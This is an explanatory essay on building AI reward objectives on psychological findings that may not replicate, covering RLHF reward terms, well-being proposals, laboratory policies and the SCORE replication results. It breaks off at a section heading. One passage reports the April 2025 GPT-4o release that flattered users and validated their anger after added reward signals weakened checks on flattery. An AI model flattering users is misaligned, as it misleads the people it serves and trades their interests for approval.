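# Building AI objectives on psychological findings that may not replicate

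## How a psychological finding becomes part of an AI objective

The objective of an AI system is what its developers train or select it to achieve. Chatbots mostly learn to give replies that people rate highly. Some researchers also want the system to improve its users' lives. They use psychology to define and measure a good life, borrowing its questionnaires, its lists of helpful behaviours and its models of how people choose. But many psychological findings are less secure than they look in print. About half of the published claims retested for *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) failed to replicate. A developer who builds a psychological finding into an objective trains the system to act on it, whether or not it is true.

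### A finding about conversation

In 2010 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues published a study of what happy people talk about. Harrison (2010), in *UA Psychologist 'Eavesdrops' on Happiness*, describes the method. Seventy-nine people wore a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes over four days. For each snippet, the researchers noted whether the wearer was alone or talking, and whether the talk was superficial or substantive. They then compared these counts with how the wearers and their friends rated each wearer's life satisfaction and happiness. The happiest participants had about a third as much small talk as the unhappiest, and twice as many substantive conversations.

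Suppose the designer of a companion chatbot reads this and decides that the chatbot should have deeper conversations with its users. The designer would change the chatbot's behavior through the reward, a number that the training process attaches to each reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the highly rated replies more likely and the others less likely.

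One common reward signal comes from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It can score any reply, so it stands in for the human raters during the rest of training. Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the usual one:

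$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the true values of the two replies to the rater, and $\beta$ sets how consistently raters pick the more valuable one. When $\beta = 1$, raters pick a reply worth one point more about 73% of the time. When $\beta = 0$, they are equally likely to pick either reply.

The designer keeps the reward model's score $P$ and adds two terms, a bonus for substance $S$ and a penalty for small talk $T$:

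$$R = P + 0.5\,S - 0.5\,T$$

In an example with invented numbers, a user complains about a football match. The reward model gives 0.9 to a reply that jokes about the referee and 0.6 to one that asks what the team means to the user. An automatic scorer gives the joke 0.2 for substance and 0.8 for small talk, and gives the question 0.6 and 0.2. With only the bonus for substance, the joke still scores higher, by 1.0 to 0.9. Once the penalty for small talk is included, the question scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.6. After many such updates, the chatbot makes fewer jokes and asks more probing questions.

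There is no good evidence for the penalty. Milek and colleagues (2018), in *"Eavesdropping on Happiness" Revisited*, pooled the original sample with three others, for a total of 486 people. Life satisfaction was still moderately associated with substantive conversation, but not reliably with small talk. FORRT's *Eavesdropping on Happiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Mehl, who took part in the new study, no longer thinks the two kinds of talk compete. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Study Shows No Evidence That Small Talk Harms Well-Being*, he now thinks small talk can lead to deeper conversation. If he is right, the penalty discourages talk that can lead to the conversations the bonus rewards.

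### Basic terms

A finding is a published claim that one thing affects another or is correlated with it. Mehl's finding is a correlation between deep talk and happiness. The recordings cannot show whether deep talk made people happier or whether happier people talked more deeply.

A construct is a psychological quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as life satisfaction or loneliness. A measure is the questionnaire, behaviour or score that researchers use to represent it. *The tradeoff of solitude?* includes measures of both life satisfaction and mood. For life satisfaction, participants rated five statements such as "In most ways my life is close to ideal" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For mood, they rated four statements such as "I feel calm and peaceful" from 1 (none of the time) to 6 (all of the time). The parent of a newborn might well score high on life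 satisfaction and low on mood. Researchers use both scales to measure well-being, or how well a person's life is going for them, so a claim that something "improves well-being" is incomplete unless readers know which scores improved.

An effect size measures how large a finding is. The statistic $d$ is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. Suppose one group has tried some exercise and the other has not, and scores in both follow the usual bell curve. If the exercise did nothing, a random person who tried it would outscore a random person who didn't 50 times in 100. At $d = 0.1$ that becomes 53 times, at $d = 0.4$ it is 61, and at $d = 0.8$ it is 71. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so the same three values of $d$ would be height differences of less than a centimetre,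 about three centimetres, and between five and six. Only the last would be easy to notice in a crowd. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) includes a worked example that uses 0.2 as a threshold, with anything closer to zero counted as practically negligible. That threshold applies to one memory experiment, and a designer whose system talks to millions of people may reasonably care about smaller effects.

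The other common statistic is the correlation $r$, which runs from -1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities move together across people. Zero means no linear relation. With two groups of equal size, $d = 0.4$ corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.2. Squaring $r$ gives the share of the variation in scores that the difference between the groups accounts for. Here that share is about 4%, so almost all of the variation in satisfaction comes from other sources.

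Preregistration guards against false findings that come from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. A researcher with four days of recordings could count minutes of deep talk, the number of deep conversations, or their share of all talk, and compare any of these with self-reports or friends' reports. Someone who has already seen the results will tend to choose a combination that shows an effect. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three features of preregistration: researchers specify the design and analysis in advance, post the plan publicly before seeing any outcomes, and report every analysis they planned.

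Replication means testing an earlier finding again with new evidence, whereas rerunning the original analysis on the original data checks only the calculations. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) define a replication as a study in which a positive result would raise confidence in the original claim and a negative result would lower it. They reject the common view that replication means repeating a procedure. They also point out that a failed replication is ambiguous, because the original result may have been a fluke, the new study may have missed a real effect, or the effect may depend on conditions that nobody had recognised. For example, later attempts to repeat Otto Loewi's Nobel-winning experiment on chemical signalling between nerves failed until researchers realised that it worked with winter frogs but not summer ones.

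### From study to behaviour

A psychological finding reaches an AI's users through six stages, any of which can go wrong: the study, the construct, the measure, the reward term, optimization, and the AI's behaviour towards users.

The study may report an effect that does not exist, as with small talk, or an association that the designer mistakes for a cause. Experiments help with the second problem. The University of Kansas' *Just one quality conversation with a friend boosts daily well-being, study shows* (2023) describes one in which researchers directed more than 900 participants to have one of seven kinds of conversation with a friend and to report that night on their feelings. The conversation helped, but it made no difference which kind people had, though the kinds included both joking around and meaningful talk. The experiment therefore gives the designer some reason to think that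 conversation improves people's days, but very little reason to favor deep conversation over other kinds.

The names used at the construct stage cause trouble because they are broader than what researchers tested. Milek and colleagues studied life satisfaction, while the Kansas experiment measured stress, connection and mood on a single day. A designer who files both under "well-being" may assume that helping people feel better in the evening will make them more satisfied with their lives. "Conversation" is also too broad, because in both lines of work it meant talk between people, and in the Kansas study face-to-face talk was more closely linked to well-being than electronic contact was. Whether any of this transfers to a chatbot is an open question that neither study addressed.

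The measure also changes, because Mehl's team listened to recordings, whereas a chatbot's developer needs a program that can score millions of replies. A measure has construct validity when it accurately reflects the construct it is meant to measure, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that AI researchers too often treat a score as the thing itself. Even the definition of the construct can stop being suitable when it is applied to a chatbot. Mehl calls a conversation substantive when the partners exchange real information at more than a trivial depth, on any topic, including the weather. A chatbot that explains a tax form easily meets that definition, but this is presumably not the kind of conversation that made the students happy.

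Turning the score into a reward term requires a weight, which can't be derived from the psychological finding. An $r$ of 0.2 across people doesn't determine how many points of politeness or accuracy a chatbot should give up for a point of depth. Developers therefore choose weights on other grounds. The reward for a mental health chatbot in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) is a weighted sum of five scores, one of them from a ready-made classifier that rates how empathetic a reply sounds. The weights add up to 4.8 instead of 1 because the researchers wanted a training signal strong enough to overcome a low learning rate, which is a sensible engineering reason but unrelated to how much empathy helps people.

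Training then increases whatever the term rewards. Mehl's happiest participants had about twice as many substantive conversations as the unhappiest, but training does not stop at that ratio, and even a true finding may no longer hold far outside the range the researchers observed. Reward terms also interact. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Among several changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

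The combined result reaches users who differ from one another. Someone who wants light conversation after a funeral gets questions about grief. Someone who finds deep conversations with the chatbot rewarding may phone a friend less often. Short-term tests can easily miss such effects. In one such test, before the GPT-4o release, a small group of users seemed to like the new version.

Uncertainty also compounds across the six stages. If errors at different stages are independent, a designer who is 80% sure that each stage is sound should be only about 26% sure that all six are.

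### Goals, markers and human models

Designers borrow from psychology in three ways, and a false finding does different damage in each.

Psychology can supply the goal itself. A developer might train a system to raise its users' scores on a life satisfaction questionnaire over several months. A false belief about what causes life satisfaction does relatively little harm in this case, at least if the developer can collect enough outcome data. For example, if the developer wrongly believes that deep conversation helps, training will not reinforce it, because it will not raise scores. Errors about the goal are more dangerous, such as a mistaken claim that the questionnaire captures how well people's lives are going. The system can then raise scores without benefiting its users. More scores will not reveal the mistake, because they come from the same questionnaire, so someone has to check the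 questionnaire against other evidence.

More often the outcome is too slow or too expensive to measure, so designers optimize a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A behavioural marker, such as the one behind the bonus for substance, is a proxy that a scorer can read off a single reply. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest others, such as whether a reply helps the user to live with ambiguity instead of resolving it too early, though they add that such markers still need validating against outcomes that matter. If the finding behind a marker is false, the system produces a great deal of behaviour that helps nobody, causes some annoyance and displaces better replies. If the true effect is the opposite, the system does more harm the better it has learned. The damage is at least traceable, because the marker is an explicit term in the formula. A developer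 who measures the outcome separately can find that the marker does not affect it and remove the term.

A human model is harder to examine. It is the assumption about how people choose that lets a learning system infer what they value, like the equation with $\beta$ above. It determines how the system interprets every recorded choice, but doesn't itself reward any behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a simulated person in a grid world who looks only a few steps ahead, and so walks to a nearby reward without considering a distant one. A learner that assumes nearly rational choice mistakes this short planning horizon for a preference, and wrongly infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more to the person than the near one.

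False psychology can also cause the opposite mistake. Horter and colleagues give less weight to human judgements that a language model rates as likely to reflect a cognitive bias. This removes errors from the training data when the bias is real, but if a designer added a supposed bias that later failed to replicate, the same procedure would discount what people sincerely want. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In the extreme case, the robot's estimate of the person's values moves strongly towards the reverse of their true values.

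How wrong the inferred values are depends on the kind of error in the human model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in the worst case a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the values, but that under milder assumptions the expected error in the values is at most proportional to the error in the model. In either case, a developer can't fix the mistake by deleting a single term, because it affects every value the system has inferred. A test that interprets new choices with the same human model will tend to confirm the mistake.

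## What AI designers now borrow from psychology

In 2026 several research groups proposed that developers train or test chatbots on whether they improve people's lives. The proposals use psychology to define a good life, score conversations, and decide which of a user's wishes a system should follow. Some of the borrowed claims would become terms in a reward function, while others only support the case for having such a reward, so a developer could drop them without changing the system.

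### Choosing what to improve

Anderson and colleagues want every provider of large language models to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next reply. Users of this mode would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge who does the task, a collaborator who thinks it through with them, or a coach who challenges them.

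The emphasis on the long term rests partly on the claim that people get used to improvements, so a gain in well-being today may not last. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2006 article by the psychologist Ed Diener and two co-authors for this. If the claim is right, a chatbot that cheers someone up for an evening can get a high rating at the end of the conversation and make no difference a month later. Anderson and colleagues would therefore ask consenting users how they are doing days or weeks afterwards.

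Anderson and colleagues suggest two existing questionnaires for studies of such a system. One is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, the five-statement questionnaire described earlier. The other, the PERMA Profiler, has separate questions on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Researchers would add outcomes specific to the problem, such as whether users regret a decision. Anderson and colleagues would use the follow-up answers only for evaluation at first, and for training once someone has validated them.

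Other groups start from a longer list of what makes a life good. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI systems that actively support human flourishing while remaining safe. The group behind it includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper is modeled on positive psychology, the movement that turned from treating mental illness to studying what makes lives go well. It uses the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's list, which covers physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. The paper adds that what makes a life good varies with culture and stage of life, and that users and communities should choose the system's goals for themselves.

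They also borrow a finding about therapy, reporting that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms as well as improve healthy lives. By analogy, they suggest that a model with something good to aim for may avoid flattery and similar faults without a separate rule against each one. Applying a claim about human patients to the training of a machine is a larger extrapolation than any other in the proposals.

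Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, write the goal as a formula. In slightly condensed notation, it is:

$$F = \sum_{j=1}^{6} \omega_j W_j, \qquad R = \alpha \Pi + \beta F$$

The six $W_j$ are scores for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and the weights $\omega_j$ add up to 1. $\Pi$ is whatever the system optimizes today, such as profit or engagement. The reward $R$ combines these well-being scores with $\Pi$, and Ruan and colleagues expect $\beta$ to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant. They also propose dividing the gain in $F$ by its cost, so a company could compare projects by their "return on flourishing".

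Two borrowed claims support this formula. The first is that extra income adds less and less to people's well-being above a moderate level. This claim is used to argue that economic output is a poor measure of progress, and it also bears on how much weight the formula should give to financial well-being. The second is that well-being goes with higher productivity and income growth. This gives businesses a reason to care about $F$, but it would not change any number in the formula.

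Surveys are slow and expensive, so Ruan and colleagues would add records such as sickness absence and visits to support services. They point out that more visits can mean that people are doing worse or that they can get help more easily. A system rewarded for reducing visits could do so by making help harder to find.

A weighted sum also lets a gain in one part of life hide a loss in another. With equal weights, $F$ rises by 1 when financial well-being rises 12 points and relational well-being falls 6. Ruan and colleagues want separate safeguards against such losses. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, an earlier test that scores models on seven dimensions, uses a geometric mean to guard against them too. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30. Ruan and colleagues say that nobody has calibrated the weights in their own formula and that the formula is not ready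 to serve as a reward function.

### Scoring a conversation

A well-being score that arrives weeks later is hard to train on, because it does not show which of a chatbot's replies helped. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages show romantic interest. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, and a rater who sees only one exchange will probably prefer it. Over several weeks, though, such replies can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation.

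Of the three training signals that Anderson and colleagues describe, a set of behavioural markers needs the fewest resources. A program might check whether a reply tolerates ambiguity, invites the user to take another perspective, and keeps sympathy separate from agreement. Anderson and colleagues cite a review of flexible perspective-taking and emotional well-being, and a meta-analysis of how short-term changes in emotion relate to well-being. The review covers a part of acceptance and commitment therapy in which people learn to observe their own thoughts from a distance. A scorer might instead reward questions about how the other person feels, which may be a different skill. Gaps like this are one reason the markers still need the validation that Anderson and colleagues call for.

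A more expensive signal comes from a value model, which reads an unfinished conversation and predicts how it will turn out. Training can then reward each reply for the change it makes to the prediction. Let $V_t$ be the prediction after $t$ replies, $T$ the number of replies, and $Y$ the outcome that the user eventually reports. If the last step pays the difference between outcome and prediction, the total reward is:

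$$(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_T - V_{T-1}) + (Y - V_T) = Y - V_0$$

Suppose the prediction starts at 5, rises to 6 after one reply and falls to 4 after the next, and the user later reports a 7. The rewards are 1, -2 and 3, which add up to 2. The intermediate predictions cancel out, and the chatbot cannot influence $V_0$, which is predicted before its first reply, so the conversation with the best reported outcome still gets the highest total reward. This is a simple case of potential-based shaping, the technique that Anderson and colleagues recommend. A poor value model can slow training by crediting the wrong replies, but it does not change the system's objective. This no longer holds if the developer stops collecting outcomes and uses the final prediction in place of $Y$. The technique also does not help developers choose the right outcome to measure.

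The signal that takes the most work to collect resembles ordinary RLHF, except that it compares whole conversations and depends on what happened later. Training would favour conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity over those that left the user wishing they had seen the problem sooner. The developer wouldn't have to divide the credit between replies, but would have to follow many users over time.

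The signals that are easier to measure depend more on published psychology, because training on a marker of perspective-taking rewards perspective-taking even if it does not help people. Anderson and colleagues propose combining their signals with separate targets for helpfulness, truthfulness and the user's agency, and setting explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest a different short-term signal: whether an interaction leaves users with a stronger sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness. These are the three basic needs in self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. Roughly, people need to feel that they act by their own choice, can do things well and are connected to others. Laukkonen and colleagues propose using changes in these feelings to predict later well-being, because long studies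 are difficult to run at scale. Anderson and colleagues cite the same theory more narrowly, to say that autonomy is vital to well-being, and then warn that too much personalization can weaken people's ties to one another.

Laukkonen and colleagues would also count it as a success when a user finishes a task and learns enough to do it alone next time. Some of their other suggestions apply to the training data, before any reward is used. Developers would include more text that shows people cooperating and caring for each other, and would build filters that distinguish moral depth from mere politeness. If an assumption about human flourishing enters through the training data, a developer can't later remove it by deleting a term from a formula.

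In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) turn many such ideas into tests, drawing on self-determination theory, VanderWeele's domains of flourishing and Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Outside experts can propose a construct if they justify it with evidence. A language model then drafts specific behaviours to look for, and the team's own experts revise them. The result is 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. A chatbot passes 460 of them by showing a desirable behaviour and the other 349 by avoiding a harmful one.

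For each metric, an AI model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, and the team's experts checked a sample. In one, a learner cannot decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the chatbot to choose. A second AI model plays the learner, presses for a direct answer and mentions that the enrolment deadline is close. After at most six turns, a third model reads the transcript. The chatbot passes if it invited the learner to weigh the courses against their own interests, but not if it only wrote out a comparison of the courses.

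Ten models passed 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviour and 53.1% of the tests for avoiding harm. They did worst on learning and skill development, at 45.9% and 16.3%. In 83.3% of the cases they checked, most expert reviewers agreed with the automated judge, so the judge can usually recognise a behaviour in a transcript. But no real users took part, so the claim that the behaviour is good for people rests on the research behind each metric. A learner who has already thought about both courses and only wants a recommendation might be better off with a chatbot that fails the test. Although ImpactBench is an evaluation, its metrics become part of the objective when a developer uses pass rates to choose between models.

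### Deciding which wishes to follow

These proposals share the assumption that what users ask for or rate highly in the moment can be a poor guide to what is good for them. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, describe human preferences as changeable, conflicted and often biased towards immediate satisfaction. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish impulsive desires from reflective ones, and suggest that a chatbot could use its memory to prioritise long-term projects over impulsive requests.

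This is a human model in the sense of the previous section, and it changes what a system infers from the same behaviour. Suppose a user who has said she wants to learn Spanish asks for a translation of her homework. A system that assumes people choose what they want infers that she wants the translation. A system that gives more weight to her long-term goals may treat the request as a lapse and offer a hint. If she has given up on Spanish and only needs to pass the course, the second system has misread her, and it may treat her complaints as further lapses.

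Anderson and colleagues cite more psychology to argue that chatbots should sometimes guide people. They write that research links self-focused attention to depression and anxiety, and attention to others to higher well-being. They also cite an experiment with preadolescents as evidence that kindness exercises can raise well-being. They conclude that following self-interested choices will not always serve a user well. They do not propose a reward for promoting kindness. If a developer added one, perhaps for suggesting that a lonely user do a friend a favour, the claim about kindness would become a behavioural marker.

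According to reactance theory, people resist when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom, so a pushy chatbot may drive away the users it is meant to help. Anderson and colleagues would let users overrule the chatbot and have it give a brief reason, tied to the user's own goals, whenever it disagrees.

### What the laboratories say

The companies' own statements rely less openly on studies. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing and to avoid flattery. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support and also show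 that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

To do this without imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. The passage names flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and honesty, encouraging connection and supporting growth as signs of care. It cites no studies, so a failed replication can't directly undermine it, but readers also have no evidence to check. The two approaches can lead to the same behaviour, since ImpactBench also rewards models for encouraging human relationships. Anthropic has also asked its users what they want. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes putting the question to 81,000 people in 159 countries, many of whom wanted more time for life outside work.

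OpenAI relies more visibly on experts. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company wants to help people make progress, learn or solve a problem and then get back to their lives. When a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving an answer. More than 90 physicians in over 30 countries helped build the rubrics OpenAI uses to evaluate complex conversations. The post names no studies, so outsiders cannot tell which findings shaped the rubrics. It also describes an informal test of whether the company's staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support.

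OpenAI prefers not to judge success by time spent or clicks, but it does treat people returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. Denton and colleagues caution that platforms recommending videos and posts also used repeat use as a proxy for long-term satisfaction, and that this often missed or worsened problems such as addiction and weakened relationships.

OpenAI has since given its advisers a larger role. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a council that will help the company "define and measure well-being". According to *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, OpenAI looked for members in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, and it remains responsible for its decisions. The company now reports working with more than 260 mental health experts, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes principles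 for users under 18. Some of the experts' advice affects the product rather than the training. For instance, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, which OpenAI was developing with the council and its network of physicians.

Findings about well-being are still more common in proposals than in training. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, explain that researchers do measure the long-term effects of chatbots, but the evidence usually becomes available after developers have built the model and rarely influences objectives, training data or evaluations. Their research paper is not a statement of Google's policy.

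### The borrowed claims

In this table, "proxy" includes behavioural markers and short-term user reports. "Possible" means the source uses the claim in an argument but proposes no score based on it.

| Borrowed claim | Who uses it | In which way |
|---|---|---|
| People get used to improvements, so short-term gains may not last | Anderson and colleagues | Goal: measure well-being later |
| Health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships are parts of a good life | Laukkonen and colleagues; Archiwaranguprok and colleagues; Ruan and colleagues | Goal |
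| Extra income adds less to well-being above a moderate level | Ruan and colleagues | Goal: look beyond economic output |
| Well-being goes with productivity and income growth | Ruan and colleagues | Goal: a reason to adopt it |
| People need autonomy, competence and relatedness | Laukkonen and colleagues; Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Proxy: users' reports; markers |
| Flexible perspective-taking goes with emotional well-being | Anderson and colleagues | Proxy: marker |
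| People learn more when a system guides their reasoning than when it does the task for them | Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Proxy: marker |
| Kindness and attention to others go with higher well-being, and self-focus with depression and anxiety | Anderson and colleagues | Proxy: possible marker |
| Heavy-handed guidance provokes resistance | Anderson and colleagues | Proxy: possible marker |
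| What people want in the moment can conflict with what they would endorse on reflection | Laukkonen and colleagues; Denton and colleagues; Askell and colleagues, without citing studies | Human model |

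## What large replication projects test, and how far effects shrink

The claims in these proposals come from the social and behavioural sciences, where the largest replication effort is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched it in 2019 to find a quick way of judging which published claims deserve trust. Testing any such method required knowing which claims hold up, so Andrew Tyner and 291 co-authors ran the replications reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026.

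### How a large replication is run

Researchers who choose which findings to retest may pick the ones they already doubt. Tyner and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, and randomly made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Each claim had to be a positive result based on a statistical test of human data. After that, the selection was no longer random, because each paper needed a team with the right skills, enough money and enough time. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164. Studies that follow people for years are hard to repeat under these constraints, so designers can probably learn less from the results about long-term well-being than about the effects found in short experiments.

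The teams obtained materials from the original authors where they could, but sometimes an exact copy would have been a worse test. If a 2009 study of American voters used President Obama as an example, a team working ten years later has to decide whether the claim was about Obama, the sitting president or leaders in general. The teams had instructions to test the claim in good faith, even if that meant changing the method. They collected new data for 98 papers, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original researchers had not used.

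Sample size determines a study's power, the probability that it will get a statistically significant result if there is an effect of a given size. A result is significant here if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect, is below 0.05. The median sample size was 206 in the original studies and 545 in the replications, and the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

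Before running a study, each team sent its design and analysis plan to an independent editor. The reviewers included at least one of the original authors, if any agreed to take part, so that they could object to the design before anyone knew the result. The team then preregistered the approved plan.

### What SCORE found

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated, meaning the new result was significant and showed the same pattern as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate falls to 49.3% when each paper counts once. Another 40.4% of papers showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. A designer who builds a claim of that last kind into a reward may train the system to do harm.

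Effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the share of variation explained fell from about 6% to 1%. For two groups of equal size, this means $d$ fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. A random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other 56 times in 100, down from 64. Psychology was typical, with 49.0% of papers replicating and a median $r$ that fell from 0.29 to 0.11. The differences between disciplines were small enough to be due to chance.

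Effects shrank most for claims tested on new data, from a median of 0.28 to 0.11. For claims tested on existing data, the median effect fell from 0.13 to 0.10, though these claims were about as likely to replicate. For a designer who needs a realistic effect size, the modest correlations from existing data sets may be a better guide than the larger effects in newly run studies, although many of these correlations cannot show causation.

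Earlier projects had reached similar results on a smaller scale. The Open Science Collaboration tried to replicate 100 psychology findings and reported in 2015 that 39% of them replicated, according to The New York Times (2026). In the Many Labs projects, many laboratories ran the same protocol to test whether results varied across samples and settings. Other teams repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics and 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Overall, about half of the well-powered replications succeeded, with effects about half their original size.

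### Why the success criteria disagree

Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve other definitions of success. Depending on the definition, between 28.6% and 74.8% of papers replicated.

A made-up example using SCORE's median values shows how this can happen. Suppose an original study with 206 people found $r = 0.25$ and a replication with 545 people found $r = 0.10$. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, is 0.12 to 0.37 for the original and 0.02 to 0.18 for the replication. The table applies six of the thirteen criteria to this pair.

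| What counts as success | This example | SCORE papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined give a significant effect | Success | 74.8% |
| The replication effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | Success | 69% |
| The replication effect is within the range expected from chance error in both studies | Success, narrowly | 51% |
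| The replication is significant, with the same pattern | Success | 49.3% |
| The replication effect is inside the original's confidence interval | Failure | 39% |
| The original effect is inside the replication's confidence interval | Failure | 28.6% |

Combining the studies is a lenient test because every original result was positive. The last criterion is strict because a large replication has a narrow confidence interval, which easily excludes an inflated original estimate. The criterion also counts a replication as a failure if its effect is much larger than the original effect.

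The right criterion depends on what the designer needs to know. Statistical significance is a reasonable guide to whether an effect exists and in which direction. A designer who relies on the effect's size, for example to decide whether a marker is worth the loss of politeness or accuracy it causes, needs the criteria that compare sizes, which gave some of the lowest success rates.

### Why findings fail

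Small samples produce exaggerated effects. In a study of 100 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.20 to reach significance. If the true correlation is 0.10, only about one such study in six will find a significant result, and any significant correlation in the right direction will be roughly double the true one or more.

This would do little harm if the other five studies were also published, but journals mostly publish significant results, so readers mainly see the lucky estimates. In 200 of the SCORE papers, the team collected every relevant result, significant or not, and 89.6% of the 3,066 results were significant.

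In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimated how true effects are distributed in three literatures covered by earlier replication projects, then used those estimates to calculate how likely a finding with a given p-value is to reach significance again in a new study of the same size. For a psychology finding, the chance is 22% at a p-value of 0.05 and 37% at 0.01. It reaches 80% only when the p-value is below 0.00005, as it was for 7 of the 68 psychology findings.

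They attribute the low rates to low power and not to publication bias, because a journal's preference for significant results changes how many findings with a p-value of 0.05 appear in print, but not how likely each is to replicate. A designer who has the p-value can therefore use these estimates without knowing how many failed studies went unpublished.

Flexible analysis is harder to measure. SCORE tested how much results depend on the choice of analysis by giving the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 74% of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion and 24% to an inconclusive result or no effect. Only 34% matched the original effect size to within 0.05 in units of $d$. This shows that the original authors often had a choice of analyses,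 but not that they chose the one that suited them. Vu and Faridani add that moving a p-value from 0.06 to just under 0.05 can't explain much, because findings on either side of the line replicate at almost the same rate. It is worse when there is no effect and a researcher tries many analyses until one appears to find one.

A simple formula, of the kind that John Ioannidis made famous in a 2005 essay on false findings, combines these causes. The prior is the share of tested hypotheses that are true:

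$$\text{share of significant findings that are true} = \frac{\text{power} \times \text{prior}}{\text{power} \times \text{prior} + 0.05 \times (1 - \text{prior})}$$

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a power of 0.35. They detect 35 of the true ones, and 5% of the 900 false ones, or 45, also reach significance by chance. Only 35 of the 80 significant findings are true, or about 44%. Larger samples that raise power to 0.80 would increase the share to 64%. If power stays at 0.35 but flexible analysis causes 15% of the false hypotheses to reach significance, the share falls to 21%.

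The prior matters even more. At the same low power, but with half of the hypotheses true, 88% of significant findings are true. A designer should therefore be more suspicious of a surprising claim, such as that one short exercise makes people happier for months, than of an expected one, such as that lonely people are less satisfied with their lives.

The 44% in the example is close to SCORE's replication rate. A rate like this could mean that half of published findings are false, or that nearly all the effects are real and each had an even chance of reaching significance again. *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences*, a blog analysis, tries to distinguish these possibilities using the strength of the evidence in 222 original findings from SCORE and the Open Science Collaboration. It estimates that 48% of all tests in these fields, including unpublished ones,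 would give a significant result, compared with 8% in the example. If so, at most 6% of the significant findings are false positives, or at most 26% if the true share of significant results is at the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval. Most failed replications would then involve real effects that are smaller than reported.

Vu and Faridani are less reassuring about findings that only just reach significance. They call an effect "near-null" if a replication of the same size would succeed less than 5% of the time. In a study of 100 people, that means a correlation below about 0.03. For a finding with a p-value of 0.05, the probability of a near-null effect is 16% in experimental economics but 76% among the experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. A near-null effect is hardly more useful to an AI designer than a false one, because users gain almost nothing when a system changes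 its behaviour to exploit it.

### In defence of the original studies

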